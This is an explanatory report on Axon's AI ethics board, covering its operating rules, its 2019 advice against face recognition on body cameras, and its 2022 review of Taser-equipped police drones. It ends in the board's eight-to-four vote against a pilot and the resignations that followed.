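# The Axon AI Ethics Board's review of Taser-equipped police drones and its 2022 vote against a pilot

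## The board and the rules for its reviews

In 2021 Axon, the US company that makes the Taser, told its outside AI ethics board that it planned a Taser for drones and robots, with a human operator firing it remotely. The board reviewed the proposal, Project ION, for about a year and in May 2022 voted eight to four against even a tightly limited police pilot. The case became well known because Axon announced Taser drones for schools less than three weeks later, and nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

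Axon started in 1993 and was called Taser until 2017, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A Taser uses compressed nitrogen to launch barbed probes, which deliver an electric current that makes a person's muscles contract involuntarily. About 94 percent of US policing agencies issue Tasers. Most people shocked by one suffer minor injuries or none, but some suffer head injuries or broken bones and a few die, as Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues noted in *Axon's Project ION* (2023), the report that the resigning members later published. Axon is also the largest US producer of body-worn cameras and runs the online platform where many police forces keep their video and other digital evidence.

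### Members, money and confidentiality

Axon set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in April 2018. Barry Friedman, a law professor and founding member, recalled in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that the company "was operating in a space that was fraught" and wanted an independent body to guide it. Most of the public detail about how the board worked comes from its members, chiefly from the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). In it, they wrote that their job was to advise Axon on AI-powered policing products, "not to formally approve particular products."

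Eleven people sat on the board in mid-2019. They included lawyers, technologists, people with backgrounds in law enforcement and in civil rights enforcement, and "at least one member from affected communities." The members conceded that the board was less diverse than it should have been. Axon had picked the first members, with some consultation. Those members suggested later ones, and the sitting board ratified them. In 2020 and early 2021 eight more people joined, including former police chiefs of Seattle and Los Angeles, the privacy scholar Danielle Citron and two members from the United Kingdom, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. After some departures, the board had twelve members when it voted on ION.

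Axon covered travel and paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each full meeting. With two meetings a year, each member could receive at most $15,000 in fees. Some members turned down the meeting fee or gave it to charity.

The Policing Project, a center at New York University School of Law, staffed the board at Axon's request, partly because members had worried that their meetings were not making enough progress. Its staff drafted agendas, led discussions, prepared material and wrote up conclusions. By June 2019 it had received $20,000 from Axon toward its expenses. Friedman directed the center, sat on the board and chaired it during the ION review. The center also co-wrote the 2023 report, with Friedman as first-named author, so the fullest account of the review comes from the people who ran it.

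Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. While a product was in development, they had to keep everything about it confidential, including their own discussions. They could talk about the technology once Axon made it public, but if Axon never brought it to production, the information stayed confidential. According to the board's first report, Axon agreed every time members wanted to tell a journalist something that the agreements arguably covered.

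The rule on abandoned products is awkward for anyone copying the arrangement. If Axon had taken the board's advice on ION and quietly shelved it, the default terms would have kept the reasons secret. Before the board broke up, Axon agreed to a public report on the ION decision, but only as a one-time concession. When Friedman and colleagues published without the company, they used only product details that Axon had already disclosed in patents, press releases and public remarks.

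### How a review was meant to run

At its first meeting, the board drew up six operating principles, worded as commitments from Axon. Under the first, which later mattered for ION, "when considering a new AI application or police technology" that might carry "substantial ethical risks," Axon would give members a chance to debate the arguments for and against it, and the most ethical way to go about it. The same principle committed Axon to "discuss new products with the board before launching" any that raised ethical concerns, for the purpose of "guidance on new product development."

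Axon had to give the board an opportunity to discuss a risky technology when the company was considering it, and a risky product before launch. The rules set no length of time for these discussions and did not cover public announcements of products still being planned. Axon and the board clashed over such an announcement in June 2022.

In the other five principles Axon undertook to give the board information. It would:

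- report on the tools it built so that others could oversee how police used its technology;
- explain the logic of its algorithms, their intended purpose and the ways people might misuse them;
- describe the training data and what it had done about bias in them;
- list every input an algorithm used when running;
- set out its data security and privacy measures.

These principles fit software better than weapons. A person decides whether to fire a Taser on a drone, so the principles on training data and inputs apply mainly to any automated help with aiming.

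In 2019 the board described Axon as "fastidious" about these commitments, to the point of inconvenience. Axon's staff spent so much of the early meetings presenting products that members had little time to talk to each other. In one case, members learned of a product shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it. After members complained, Axon began sending briefings and short videos in advance and scheduling meetings around its development timelines. This change in practice solved the problem of short notice, but the operating principles attached to the 2019 report still contain no deadline for giving the board notice.

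For the substance of a review the board wrote an evaluation framework, which it published in the same report. Discussion starts from a use case, meaning one specific purpose and setting for a product, and goes through four steps:

1. Describe the use case without trying to settle the details of the design.
2. Begin to evaluate the benefits, including unintended effects.
3. Begin to evaluate the costs, again including unintended ones.
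4. Look for design features that would increase the benefits and reduce the costs.

The order of the steps matters because if members cannot find a meaningful benefit at step 2, the use case can fail there without a debate about safeguards. Several use cases failed this way. A design change at step 4 can send members back to steps 2 and 3. The board warned that the framework was not a "calculator," since people could reasonably disagree about how to weigh values. It left police departments and their communities to consider financial costs.

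On benefits, members asked what problem the product was meant to solve, how large that problem was, and how certain it was that the technology would help. They did not accept "law enforcement needs" as an answer unless it came with the public safety goal behind the need. They also asked whether anyone had evaluated the product, whether its benefits would reach everyone evenly, and what countermeasures people might take against it.

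The cost side has seven questions:

- Could police use or misuse the product outside the use case?
- Would it lead to more stops, tickets, arrests or imprisonment, or to counterproductive policing?
- What would it do to privacy, given whose data it captures, how long agencies keep them and who has access?
- Could it create racial or other disparities, through its design or through the way officers use it?
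- Would it make Axon or the police less open with the public?
- Could it contribute to violations of legal rights, such as unlawful searches or excessive force?
- What other social costs might there be?

Under the last question, the board listed effects on particular groups such as children, a community's historic reasons for distrust, how competitors would respond to Axon's precedent, and human rights abroad. It also listed mission creep, the spread of a tool beyond its original purpose, "either over time or in response to critical events." Members wrote this three years before Axon responded to a school shooting with a new use for ION.

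The board also insisted that reviewers take account of "the realities of policing in America." Its example was a camera that identifies a driver who has forgotten her license. Police could be required to get the driver's consent, but people often do not feel free to refuse an officer. The board cited an analysis of 18 million traffic stops in North Carolina in which officers were twice as likely to carry out consent searches on black men as on white men. A safeguard that seems good in principle may therefore do little in practice, and most of the members who voted against the ION pilot reasoned in much the same way.

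The full board met twice a year for about two days each time, which left little time for this kind of work, so it formed subcommittees. The first, on face recognition, held regular phone calls that included Axon employees. A later one, on ION, did research, consulted Axon's staff and drafted preliminary recommendations for the full board. Members wanted to be involved as early as possible, preferably before Axon had begun any design work, because design changes may become prohibitively expensive later.

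Axon employees with ethical concerns could go to Mike Wagers or to the board's ombudsperson, a member the board chose each year. Wagers, an Axon employee, was the liaison to the board and was outside the AI team's chain of command. Tracy Ann Kosa was the ombudsperson in 2019 and met with employees.

### What the rules left out

The published rules set no voting procedure or minimum notice period, and they do not require Axon to answer the board's advice or follow it. These are ordinary matters for a charter to settle. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, discusses the choices, including the size of the majority, quorums, abstentions and proxy votes, and uses Meta's Oversight Board as a running example. The Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present. Its members get at least eight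 weeks' written notice of a meeting in person and, except in an imminent emergency, at least two days' notice of a remote one. Its content decisions bind Meta.

Axon's board had little need for a voting rule at first because it often reached consensus, and the full board agreed to everything in the 2019 report. Friedman told The Record that for ION, members took turns giving their views, debated them, and then voted. Eight of the twelve voted against the pilot, a clear majority, so the lack of a voting rule probably didn't affect the result. The other two gaps mattered more. The board could ask Axon to respond publicly to its advice, and did so in 2019, but no rule required Axon to respond.

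There is no sign that a later charter filled these gaps. The Policing Project's summary of the board's 2020 report listed new members and said that Axon had built the evaluation framework into its product development, but mentioned no new rule on votes, notice or replies. When the members resigned in June 2022, they called themselves "advisory only" in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) and accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. Some doubt remains because the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* (2019) directed readers to a "charter" on Axon's website as well as the operating principles. The Markup found that the board's principles and reports appeared to be gone from that site by September 2023.

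Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, defended the board's advisory role in a public question session on Reddit in June 2022, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Smith wrote that the board existed to bring "police-skeptical view points" into a company that makes tools for police. If it had governing rights, he argued, Axon would have to balance it with more "pro-public safety views," which would defeat its purpose.

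This argument has some merit, because a company that gives a panel power over its products will care much more about who sits on it, and a panel chosen for balance might well raise fewer objections. But the argument only applies to a veto. Axon could have promised two weeks' notice and a written reply without giving anyone governing rights. The board was also never made up only of skeptics, since, as Smith pointed out, its former police chiefs supported the drone proposal.

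Civil rights groups had wanted a tougher body from the beginning. On April 26, 2018, as the board was starting work, a coalition wrote to it with four demands. EFF's *42 Organizations Letter to Axon's AI Ethics Board* (2018) gives the number of signatories in its title; they included the ACLU, the NAACP and EFF itself, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The coalition wanted the board to:

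- declare some products categorically unethical, above all real-time face recognition on body cameras;
- center its deliberations on the people most affected, including survivors of mass incarceration and of police violence;
- press Axon to limit what customers did with its products, through design, contract terms and refusals to sell, and recommend against any product whose misuse Axon could not effectively limit;
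- review all of Axon's digital products.

The board met these demands only in part. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon had invited declined to join, some because of the non-disclosure agreements, and the members wrote in 2019 that they regretted their absence. The board also decided it had neither the time nor the expertise to vet every product. It moved closer to the coalition on misuse. In early meetings, Axon said it could not police misuse or dictate its customers' policies, and the board repeatedly pointed out that the company already controlled some aspects of how its products were used.

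### Face recognition, 2019

The board's first public advice concerned face recognition, the technology at the top of the coalition's list. NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) explained that cameras were getting cheaper and that real-time face recognition could help Axon sell the software subscriptions it was turning to for revenue. Smith said in April 2018 that Axon was not developing the technology but had it "under active consideration," according to the IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*.

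Members first educated themselves and sent Axon detailed technical questions. Then they applied the framework to three of the less controversial use cases: a driver without a license, missing people whose families had registered them, and a short local "most wanted" list. Each was harder to assess than it looked. For instance, nobody knew how often police took a driver to the station just to check their identity, so members could only guess at the size of the benefit.

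The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and gave no verdict on the separate use cases. Members argued that a claim of 99 percent accuracy means little without knowing the distance, the lighting and whether the camera is moving, and that the technology performed poorly on body cameras. It also made more errors with people of color, women and young people, which the members called "a complete non-starter." They asked Axon not to develop face-matching products for its cameras or its evidence platform. They also said no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process, a condition that most of them later wanted for the ION pilot too.

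Axon accepted the advice the day the report came out. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quoted Smith's statement that the company would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time," which was a little narrower than the board's request. The Policing Project described the commitment more broadly, saying Axon had agreed to the board's call not to proceed with face-matching products.

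The concession on face matching was real, but Axon gave up fairly little. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so it had no finished design to abandon. The board's later advice concerned products that were further along. Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, an in-car camera system that reads license plates. After members objected to a tool for submitting social media posts as evidence, the company disconnected the tool from its public evidence-gathering platform. The nine members who resigned wrote that they had "seen Axon reject our advice on some prior occasions," but they had stayed on the board after those rejections.

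## How the board narrowed the proposal and designed the pilot

Axon planned ION as a module that police could attach to different drones and robots. The full board discussed the ION subcommittee's drafts at its regular meetings. If it kept to two meetings a year, the full board could have discussed ION only two or three times before voting. The subcommittee probably did much of the detailed work, but Friedman and colleagues do not say who sat on it.

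### One use case

Police could use such a module for many purposes, and the board's evaluation framework required starting from a specific one. Several members thought that some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests or patrolling the border, were too inappropriate to discuss further. With Axon's agreement, the board decided to evaluate a single scenario, in which police would use a Taser drone instead of a gun because getting close to an armed person would endanger officers. Friedman and colleagues describe the person in this scenario as "an armed individual" in one place and just "an individual" in another, and a real policy would have had to specify whether the person must be armed.

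The board thought this was the most compelling use for ION, mainly because of the Taser's short range. A Taser 7 cartridge reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually have to be closer than that to hit reliably. Friedman and colleagues cite the "21-foot rule," the idea that an average person can sprint 21 feet in 1.5 seconds. An officer close enough to use a Taser on someone with a knife therefore has very little time to react if the person charges. An officer that close to someone with a gun is in even more danger. So police often use firearms, which work from farther away. ION would bring the Taser close to the person while the officer stayed back.

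This argument depends on the Taser working once it is in range, which it does not always do. WCBE (2019), a public radio station, reported that two Tasers failed to subdue Charles Hollstein in Zion, Illinois, in 2016, and an officer shot and killed him during the struggle. A drone would bring the Taser into range but would not by itself make the probes more effective.

The board started with the strongest case for using ION. If it rejected ION there, the rejection would presumably apply to weaker uses too, while an approval would have covered only that use.

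### Designing first and voting later

The board then put off voting on whether Axon should go ahead until it had designed the best pilot it could, with every safeguard members thought it needed. When they voted, members assumed that Axon would implement the whole design.

Members gave two reasons for this order. In the 2023 report, they explained that arming drones was a big step and that they wanted to see whether it made sense in specific terms rather than debate it in the abstract. In their resignation statement, which the Policing Project published in June 2022, they wrote that they had been firm about the controls a responsible pilot would need because they knew Axon "might proceed despite our recommendation not to."

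Both reasons are sensible, but they call for different designs. A pilot meant to test the idea should be as good as possible, so that the company can't easily answer a vote against it by adding another safeguard. If the aim is to restrain a company that may ignore the advice, the controls need exact thresholds and clear priorities, so that they still help even when the company adopts only half of them. The board's design is better suited to testing the idea. The board didn't rank its safeguards, and it left several important numbers blank. Members also took a risk by writing conditions for a product that most of them went on to oppose, since Axon could have launched ION and pointed to the board's safeguards.

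### The safeguards

The board began by refining the principles Axon had written for ION. Under Axon's version, police were to use ION to save lives, so operators would have to de-escalate when possible and use only non-deadly force. People would be accountable for their decisions to use force, and a review would follow every use. ION would also verify each user's identity and log all activity. The board's own list was much longer and covered product design, agency policy, training and sales.

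The board ruled out firearms and any other weapon designed to kill. It also ruled out autonomous weapons and required a person to decide on each shot separately. An operator could not, for example, give the drone a standing instruction to fire at anyone holding a gun.

For the pilot, the board added a lock-out that would keep the Taser from firing until a supervisor confirmed that using it complied with the agency's policy. If the policy allowed ION only against armed people, for example, the supervisor would have to confirm that the person was armed. The board did not say where the supervisor had to be, what they had to be able to see or how long a confirmation would last.

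Members agreed unanimously that ION must be accurate in different weather, have controls against misfires and targeting errors, and be secure against hacking, but they declined to set exact benchmarks. If Axon wanted to use AI to help aim the Taser, the software would first have to undergo a public, independent audit for racial and other bias. The board did not say what result would count as failing.

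Several design rules dealt with what the public could find out:

- Each drone would carry markings that identified it as a police vehicle and named the agency.
- It would record video of the whole incident, whether or not anyone fired.
- Agencies would have to use a public portal showing the type of offense, the outcome and redacted video of each incident. They could wait "a reasonable period of time," which the board did not define. If local law prohibited the portal outright, Axon should not sell ION there.
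- Axon would collect data on accuracy and on outcomes such as rates of force, and give anonymized figures to researchers and the public.

Before using ION, an agency would need authorization from a legislature and an internal policy that met Axon's minimum requirements. One member dissented, arguing that the internal policy was enough. The Policing Project left this dissent out of its two-page summary. The board did not say which legislature had to approve, though for a city police department the obvious one is the city council.

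The internal policy would have to prohibit every use that it did not expressly permit. It would also need its own rules on force, because a remote operator does not face the same danger as an officer standing ten feet away. The board could not settle what those rules should be and called for more study. This is probably the most serious gap in the design, because the lock-out depends on a supervisor confirming that a shot complies with the policy, which is impossible until the rules on force are settled.

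Operators would have to try de-escalation first unless the person posed an imminent threat to others. Officers would have to be at the scene, and the operator would have to see both the drone and the person before firing, unless that would endanger officers. These exceptions could apply to much of the pilot's intended use, because the board chose situations in which it is dangerous to be near an armed person, and in many of them officers could say that getting a clear view was also too dangerous. After each use, a supervisor or an independent body would investigate, and a public report would follow.

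Axon and the pilot agency would jointly train operators to fly and fire accurately around wind, obstacles and bystanders, to follow the rules on using ION, and to de-escalate through a drone or robot. The board did not settle how training would work after the pilot. It considered letting Axon certify and periodically retest every user, and it also considered having Axon publish best practices and leave the rest to state training agencies.

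Axon would vet customers and refuse to sell to countries with a history of human rights abuses. It agreed to limit the pilot to the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It would also need a way to disable or take back ION if a customer used it inappropriately. One option was to sell ION as a service, so that Axon could cut off access. The board put off choosing a method, and did not define inappropriate use or say who would judge it.

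The published design doesn't specify how long the pilot would last, how many drones it would use, or what results would count as success or make Axon stop. Axon would have collected plenty of data, but nobody had decided in advance how to interpret it.

### An invented incident

The following invented incident shows how the safeguards would work together. A city council has approved the pilot, and the police department's policy allows ION only against armed people whom officers cannot safely approach. One evening a caller reports a man with a knife on the top floor of a parking garage. The dispatcher sends two officers and a trained operator with a drone.

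The operator logs in, and the drone takes off with the department's name on its side and its camera recording. The officers stay behind a car about 60 feet from the man and try to talk to him. If he puts the knife down, the incident ends without a shot.

Instead, he starts walking toward a stairwell where a resident is standing. He is now an imminent threat, so the operator no longer has to try de-escalation first and asks the supervisor to release the lock. The supervisor, watching the video from elsewhere, has to decide whether the man is holding a knife or something else, such as a phone, that looks like one in poor light. If the video link drops, the Taser presumably stays locked.

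If the check takes five seconds, a person running at the speed assumed in the 21-foot rule covers 70 feet in that time. The lock-out therefore suits a standoff much better than a sudden attack, in which the officers would probably use their guns. The supervisor could save time by confirming early that the man is armed and letting the operator decide when to fire. The board's example of the lock-out seems to allow this, but the confirmation would be out of date if the man dropped the knife before the operator fired.

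Even if the supervisor releases the lock in time, a pillar might now hide the man from the operator, who could see him only on the screen. The operator could move into the open or rely on the safety exception and fire without a direct view. Wind might spoil the shot. If the Taser works, the man will fall onto concrete, and the officers will still have to cross the garage to handcuff him. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025) note in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* that police who use Tasers from drones may need longer shocks because of the distance. The board's safeguards don't limit the length of a shock.

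Afterwards the department investigates and publishes a report. Under the board's rules, the supervisor who released the lock could also run the investigation. The video goes onto the portal after an unspecified wait. If it shows that the man was holding a phone, the public can see the mistake. In that case Axon can also disable the department's drones, if it has built a way to do so and decides that one mistaken shot justifies it.

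### Do Tasers replace guns?

The case for the pilot depended partly on whether officers with Tasers would use them instead of guns, or in situations where they would otherwise have used less force or none. Board members wanted to know which, and whether the answer was different in the United Kingdom, where most officers do not carry firearms. Axon agreed to fund a literature review, which Jennifer Doleac and Maya Mikdash wrote. The version that Friedman and colleagues cite dates from December 2022, seven months after the vote, and they do not say whether members saw an earlier draft.

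Doleac and Mikdash found that most of the research could not separate cause from effect. They identified three studies that could, and the results were mixed.

The first used data from Chicago, where the police department issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers in March 2010. Until then, only sergeants and field training officers had carried them. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, compared changes in the two groups' use of force using 36,112 incident reports from 2005 to 2015. At first, Tasers raised patrol officers' total use of force by an estimated 10 percent, though this result was only marginally significant. After the department retrained its officers on a new Taser model in late 2012, the estimated effect was a 14 percent reduction.

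That reduction is uncertain because it depends on a comparison with sergeants. Patrol officers used force about as often after the retraining as before 2010, at 2.63 incidents a month per 100 officers compared with 2.59. The estimate is negative because the sergeants' rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03, and Ba and Grogger assumed that patrol officers would have followed the same trend without Tasers. The retraining also covered both groups, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Friedman and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that training matters, which is plausible, but they date Axon's new training materials to 2012, while Ba and Grogger date them to 2010 and 2011.

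Ba and Grogger found no significant change in police use of firearms in either period, and they again found no decrease in a follow-up article, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). But only 733 incidents in the first study involved firearms. The estimate for the period after the retraining was a drop of about a third, with a margin of error that included both a much larger drop and an increase. What the Chicago result means for ION is also unclear. A drone might help if officers kept shooting because people were out of Taser range, but a drone with a lock-out probably would not help if they shot because they had only a second or two to act.

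The Las Vegas study came closer to the board's use case because it included potentially lethal resistance. Researchers randomly assigned officers to carry Tasers or not and put them through training scenarios. Ba and Grogger report that when the resistance was potentially lethal, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their firearms, compared with 7 of 32 with Tasers. The difference is large, but the sample was small and nobody was in real danger.

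The British evidence is less favorable to Tasers. *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports a year-long trial with the City of London police, who cover the capital's financial district. The researchers randomly assigned an officer with a Taser to 400 shifts and compared them with 400 shifts without one, according to the University of Cambridge. Officers carrying Tasers used force 48 percent more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts. Colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used it 19 percent more often, and the overall increase across the Taser shifts was 23 percent. Force included handcuffing and restraint, and officers fired a Taser only twice all year. Ariel and colleagues think the sight of the weapon made people more aggressive and officers responded in kind.

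Friedman and colleagues caution that the trial "did not randomize which officers were equipped with Tasers," so the officers who carried them may have been more aggressive to begin with. They may be right, but they don't mention that the researchers randomized the shifts, which makes the trial sound weaker than it was. Randomizing shifts guards against differences in workload or time of day, but it guards against differences in officers' aggressiveness only if the same officers also worked the Taser-free shifts. Whether they did is unclear from the paper's abstract and the university's account. The increase among officers without Tasers is harder to explain by who signed up to carry one, although an aggressive colleague might affect a whole shift.

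The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that the City of London Police was small and unusual, with fewer than 700 officers (PoliticsHome, *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*). This is a good reason to put little weight on the rarest outcomes, such as assaults on officers, of which there were six during Taser shifts and three during the others. But the overall increase in the use of force was statistically significant. Ariel and colleagues suggested keeping Tasers out of sight, which would be difficult on a clearly marked police drone.

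From these three studies, Friedman and colleagues raised the possibility that Tasers reduce force where most police carry guns and increase it where most do not. The Chicago finding fits this poorly, since force there rose at first. Still, the British result is a reason to doubt whether the pilot should have been open to the United Kingdom.

More recent evidence supports the assumption behind the board's use case that Tasers sometimes replace guns. Monroe, Hatz and Eck (2024), in *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force*, studied changes in how US Courts of Appeals treat Tasers under the law on excessive force. When courts became more restrictive, police shot and killed more people, as one would expect if some officers who couldn't use a Taser used a gun instead. But these rulings restricted a weapon that officers already carried, and adding Taser-equipped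 drones could change their behavior in other ways.

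## The vote of eight to four and the reasons on each side

The board voted eight to four against recommending that Axon run the pilot. Friedman and colleagues write that the vote "assumed Axon's implementation of all aspects of the Board's pilot design," so a no vote meant rejecting the pilot even with every safeguard in place. Friedman, who chaired the meeting, told The Record that it was "easily our most fraught ever."

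The board voted in May 2022, according to the Policing Project (2023), but no source gives the day. Friedman and colleagues write that the vote came less than three weeks before Axon's announcement of June 2, which means May 13 or later. The announcement, reprinted in Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022), says the board reviewed police use of the drones before the mass shootings in Buffalo, on May 14, and Uvalde. If both statements are exact, the board voted on about May 13.

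According to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*, Axon asked the board about a pilot in 2021 and again in May 2022, and a majority opposed it both times. Friedman and colleagues record only one vote. WIRED may have counted early objections as opposition, since the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) mentions both the vote and "deep concerns" about the police proposal. But if most members were already opposed in 2021, a year of designing safeguards may not have changed many minds.

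### The benefit and the harms

All twelve voters accepted that the pilot had a good purpose. US police were shooting and killing more than 1,000 people a year, and a Taser that worked from a distance might save some of them. Friedman recalled that the board's police members "told stories about horror shows they'd experienced in their departments," involving deaths that something like ION might have prevented.

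Members also listed nine harms, several of which concerned how officers would use force. Police had used ordinary Tasers on young children, people in handcuffs and people who resisted only verbally. The Record describes a 2017 case in Cincinnati in which an officer used a Taser twice on a 14-year-old who had run from a stop over a stolen car. The boy had nothing to do with the car, and he broke his collarbone when he fell. One study that Friedman and colleagues cite found that criminal misuse of Tasers was apparently rare. But members worried that ION would give officers another weapon to misuse and lead them to use more force overall, as Chicago's officers seem to have done at first.

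Distance might make this worse. Research on military drones suggests that operators can come to see people as figures on a screen, and that they may feel less responsible when a team makes the decision. The board's lock-out would have required a supervisor to confirm each shot, making it a team decision. That might prevent some bad shots, but it might also make the operator and supervisor feel less responsible for any shots they took.

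Distance also makes it harder to apply the law on police force. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to use only reasonable force, and courts judge this from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, who may fear for their life, while a drone operator behind a wall has less to fear. Police departments disagree about how serious a use of force a Taser is, so they have no common standard to adapt for ION.

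Other possible harms involved the public. People might panic at the sight of an armed drone and hurt each other trying to get away. They might also turn against unarmed drones and robots, some of which could be useful. Armed drones could make police more like soldiers, or make them look that way, and departments might fly them mostly over Black and brown neighborhoods.

A drone could also crash, miss its target in bad weather or be hacked. Members worried too that officers would get used to working from a distance and stay back when they should go in person, for example to negotiate with a hostage-taker.

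Most of the evidence for these harms came from ordinary Tasers and military drones, because there was no record of police using a product like ION. This made the harms hard to measure, but the benefit was just as uncertain.

### The argument for going ahead

Friedman and colleagues give the four yes votes a single paragraph. Only one of the nine former members who wrote the report is known to have voted yes, so the argument may have been fuller in the meeting. It has four steps:

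1. Police shootings are a tragic problem that has resisted other solutions.
2. Police with remote Tasers could reduce the number of deaths substantially.
3. The ethical problems are serious, but the safeguards would reduce the harms enough to justify trying.
4. Axon should therefore run a pilot in a small number of cities.

The first step was well supported. The Press Herald reported that police shot and killed 1,096 people in 2022, the most since The Washington Post began counting in 2015. The second step was largely a guess, because the Taser studies were mixed and none of them involved drones. The majority mainly disputed the third step.

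Some of the yes voters put particular weight on democratic authorization, the requirement that a legislature approve ION before police used it. This would let elected representatives, rather than Axon or a police chief, decide whether their residents should take the risk. It would also give opponents a public chance to stop the pilot. But a council's approval would not make officers follow the rules, and a council in one city cannot consent on behalf of people in another if the drones spread.

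### The argument against

The majority agreed that ION might save lives and that Axon was willing to build in safeguards, but objected that many of the safeguards depended on the police. This objection fit the terms of the vote, which required members to assume that Axon would adopt every safeguard, but not that every officer would obey. As in their 2019 framework, they wanted to judge the rules by how policing works in practice.

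Friedman and colleagues give five reasons for this view. They describe their account as a composite, so some of the eight may have accepted only part of it. The reasons also differ in how well they apply to a pilot in a few carefully chosen cities rather than to general sale.

Police departments often fail to enforce their policies. This counts against a pilot, but less than against general sale. In a pilot, Axon would help with the training, every incident would be on video, and the public could see the results. Still, the supervisor who released the lock would work for the same department as the operator.

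Under qualified immunity, a US legal doctrine, people cannot win damages from an officer unless the officer violated clearly established law. Courts often require an earlier decision that found very similar conduct unlawful. Even when an officer loses or settles, the employer usually pays (indemnification), so officers almost never contribute their own money.

This reason applies fully to a US pilot and may even be strongest there, because the first people hurt by a Taser drone would have few earlier court decisions to cite. Axon could disable a department's drones without waiting for a court, but that would punish the department and not necessarily the officer.

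Members had designed the pilot for an "ideal" agency, but real agencies are uneven. The United States has about 18,000 of them, from forces with a handful of officers to forces with thousands, and the Department of Justice has investigated agencies of every size. This unevenness is mainly an objection to general sale, since Axon could choose good departments for a pilot. It is still a serious objection, because Axon's clients already included about 17,000 of the 18,000 agencies by the company's own count, as Dastin and Dave reported for Reuters.

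**Rehired officers.** Axon can vet a department, but the department chooses its officers, and many officers fired for misconduct find work at another agency. A study in Florida found that agencies in the state employed just under 1,100 previously fired officers in an average year. A pilot could largely avoid this problem, because Axon and the department could check the record of each operator they trained. Friedman and colleagues mostly concede this, and say the doubt was whether Axon could know its customers after a wider release.

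Some members thought expensive weapons would draw investment away from alternatives to police, such as sending other responders to people in a mental health crisis. Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) reports that one in five people killed by police that year showed signs of mental or behavioral health problems, and that 89 percent of those deaths followed a call for service. But a small pilot would have cost little, Axon could have paid for it, and the board's framework did not cover financial costs.

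So only the first two grounds count heavily against a small pilot. The majority replied that a successful pilot would lead to sales. Friedman told The Record that he and other opponents thought policing was too uneven to make ION "a commercially viable product." If general sale would be wrong however well the pilot went, there is little reason to run one, and a good result would make sales harder to resist.

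The reply is reasonable, but it holds only if Axon could not or would not have stopped after the pilot. The board could have supported a pilot if Axon agreed to return for a second vote before selling ION. Friedman and colleagues don't say whether members discussed this option. The board would have had to trust Axon to keep the agreement, because it had no power to enforce it.

### Competitors and other countries

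Members disagreed about what other companies would do. If Axon was first to sell a Taser drone and did it responsibly, customers and lawmakers might come to expect the same safeguards from everyone. Or competitors might rush out cheaper drones without those safeguards, and Axon might then drop its own to keep up. Members also worried that repressive governments would copy the design, and that police who got used to Taser drones would move on to deadlier weapons.

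Friedman and colleagues offer little evidence for either prediction. They cite an article about China's imitations of foreign military aircraft to support the risk of copying. Axon is large enough that it could plausibly set a standard, but the standard would last only as long as Axon wanted to keep it.

In 2016, before anyone sold a Taser drone, Dallas police negotiated for hours with a gunman suspected of killing five officers, then killed him with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. The police chief said other options would have put officers in grave danger, which is close to the situation the board had chosen for ION. A supporter of the pilot could say that a Taser drone might have given Dallas another option, while an opponent could cite the case as an example of how quickly police find new uses for a machine.

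The case for ION also varied by country. In the most recent year of data that the board used, police killed eleven people in Germany and three in England and Wales. Germany has about a quarter of the US population, so the US rate was more than twenty times higher. Some members wanted separate decisions for the United States and other countries, but the board voted once, on a pilot that could have included the United Kingdom and the European Union. Limiting the pilot to the United States would have removed this objection while giving up little, though it probably wouldn't have persuaded members whose main worry was American policing.

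### Axon's estimates

In 2023, after the vote, Axon responded to a shareholder proposal to end the project by estimating how many of the fatal police shootings in The Washington Post's database could have gone differently, The Markup reported. The yearly numbers in this table come from applying Axon's percentages to the 1,096 deaths in 2022.

| Equipment | Axon's estimate | Deaths in a year like 2022 |
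|---|---|---|
| Better handheld Taser with a longer range | around 40% | about 440 |
| Drone with a less-lethal weapon | 57% | about 625 |
| Both | up to 72% | up to about 790 |

If the better handheld Taser is coming anyway, the drone would raise the share of deaths prevented by at most 32 percentage points, or about 350 deaths a year. That would still be a very large benefit.

Axon did not explain its method when The Markup asked, so nobody outside the company can check these figures. Axon said a drone "could likely have been used" in 57 percent of the shootings, but to save the person, the drone would have had to arrive in time and the Taser would have had to work. APM Reports (2019) found that officers in some large departments rated their Tasers effective as little as 55 percent of the time, while Axon had claimed between 80 and 97 percent. If Axon's 57 percent does not already allow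 for Taser failures, a 55 percent success rate would cut the 625 to about 340.

A Taser failure can end in a shooting. APM Reports found more than 250 fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2017 in which a Taser had first failed to subdue the person. Government Technology reported that officers had used Tasers in 10 percent of the incidents in Axon's database of gun deaths involving police.

Later trends don't settle the disagreement. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* says that gun deaths between police and the public fell nearly 10 percent from their peak, but that it is too early to claim causation.

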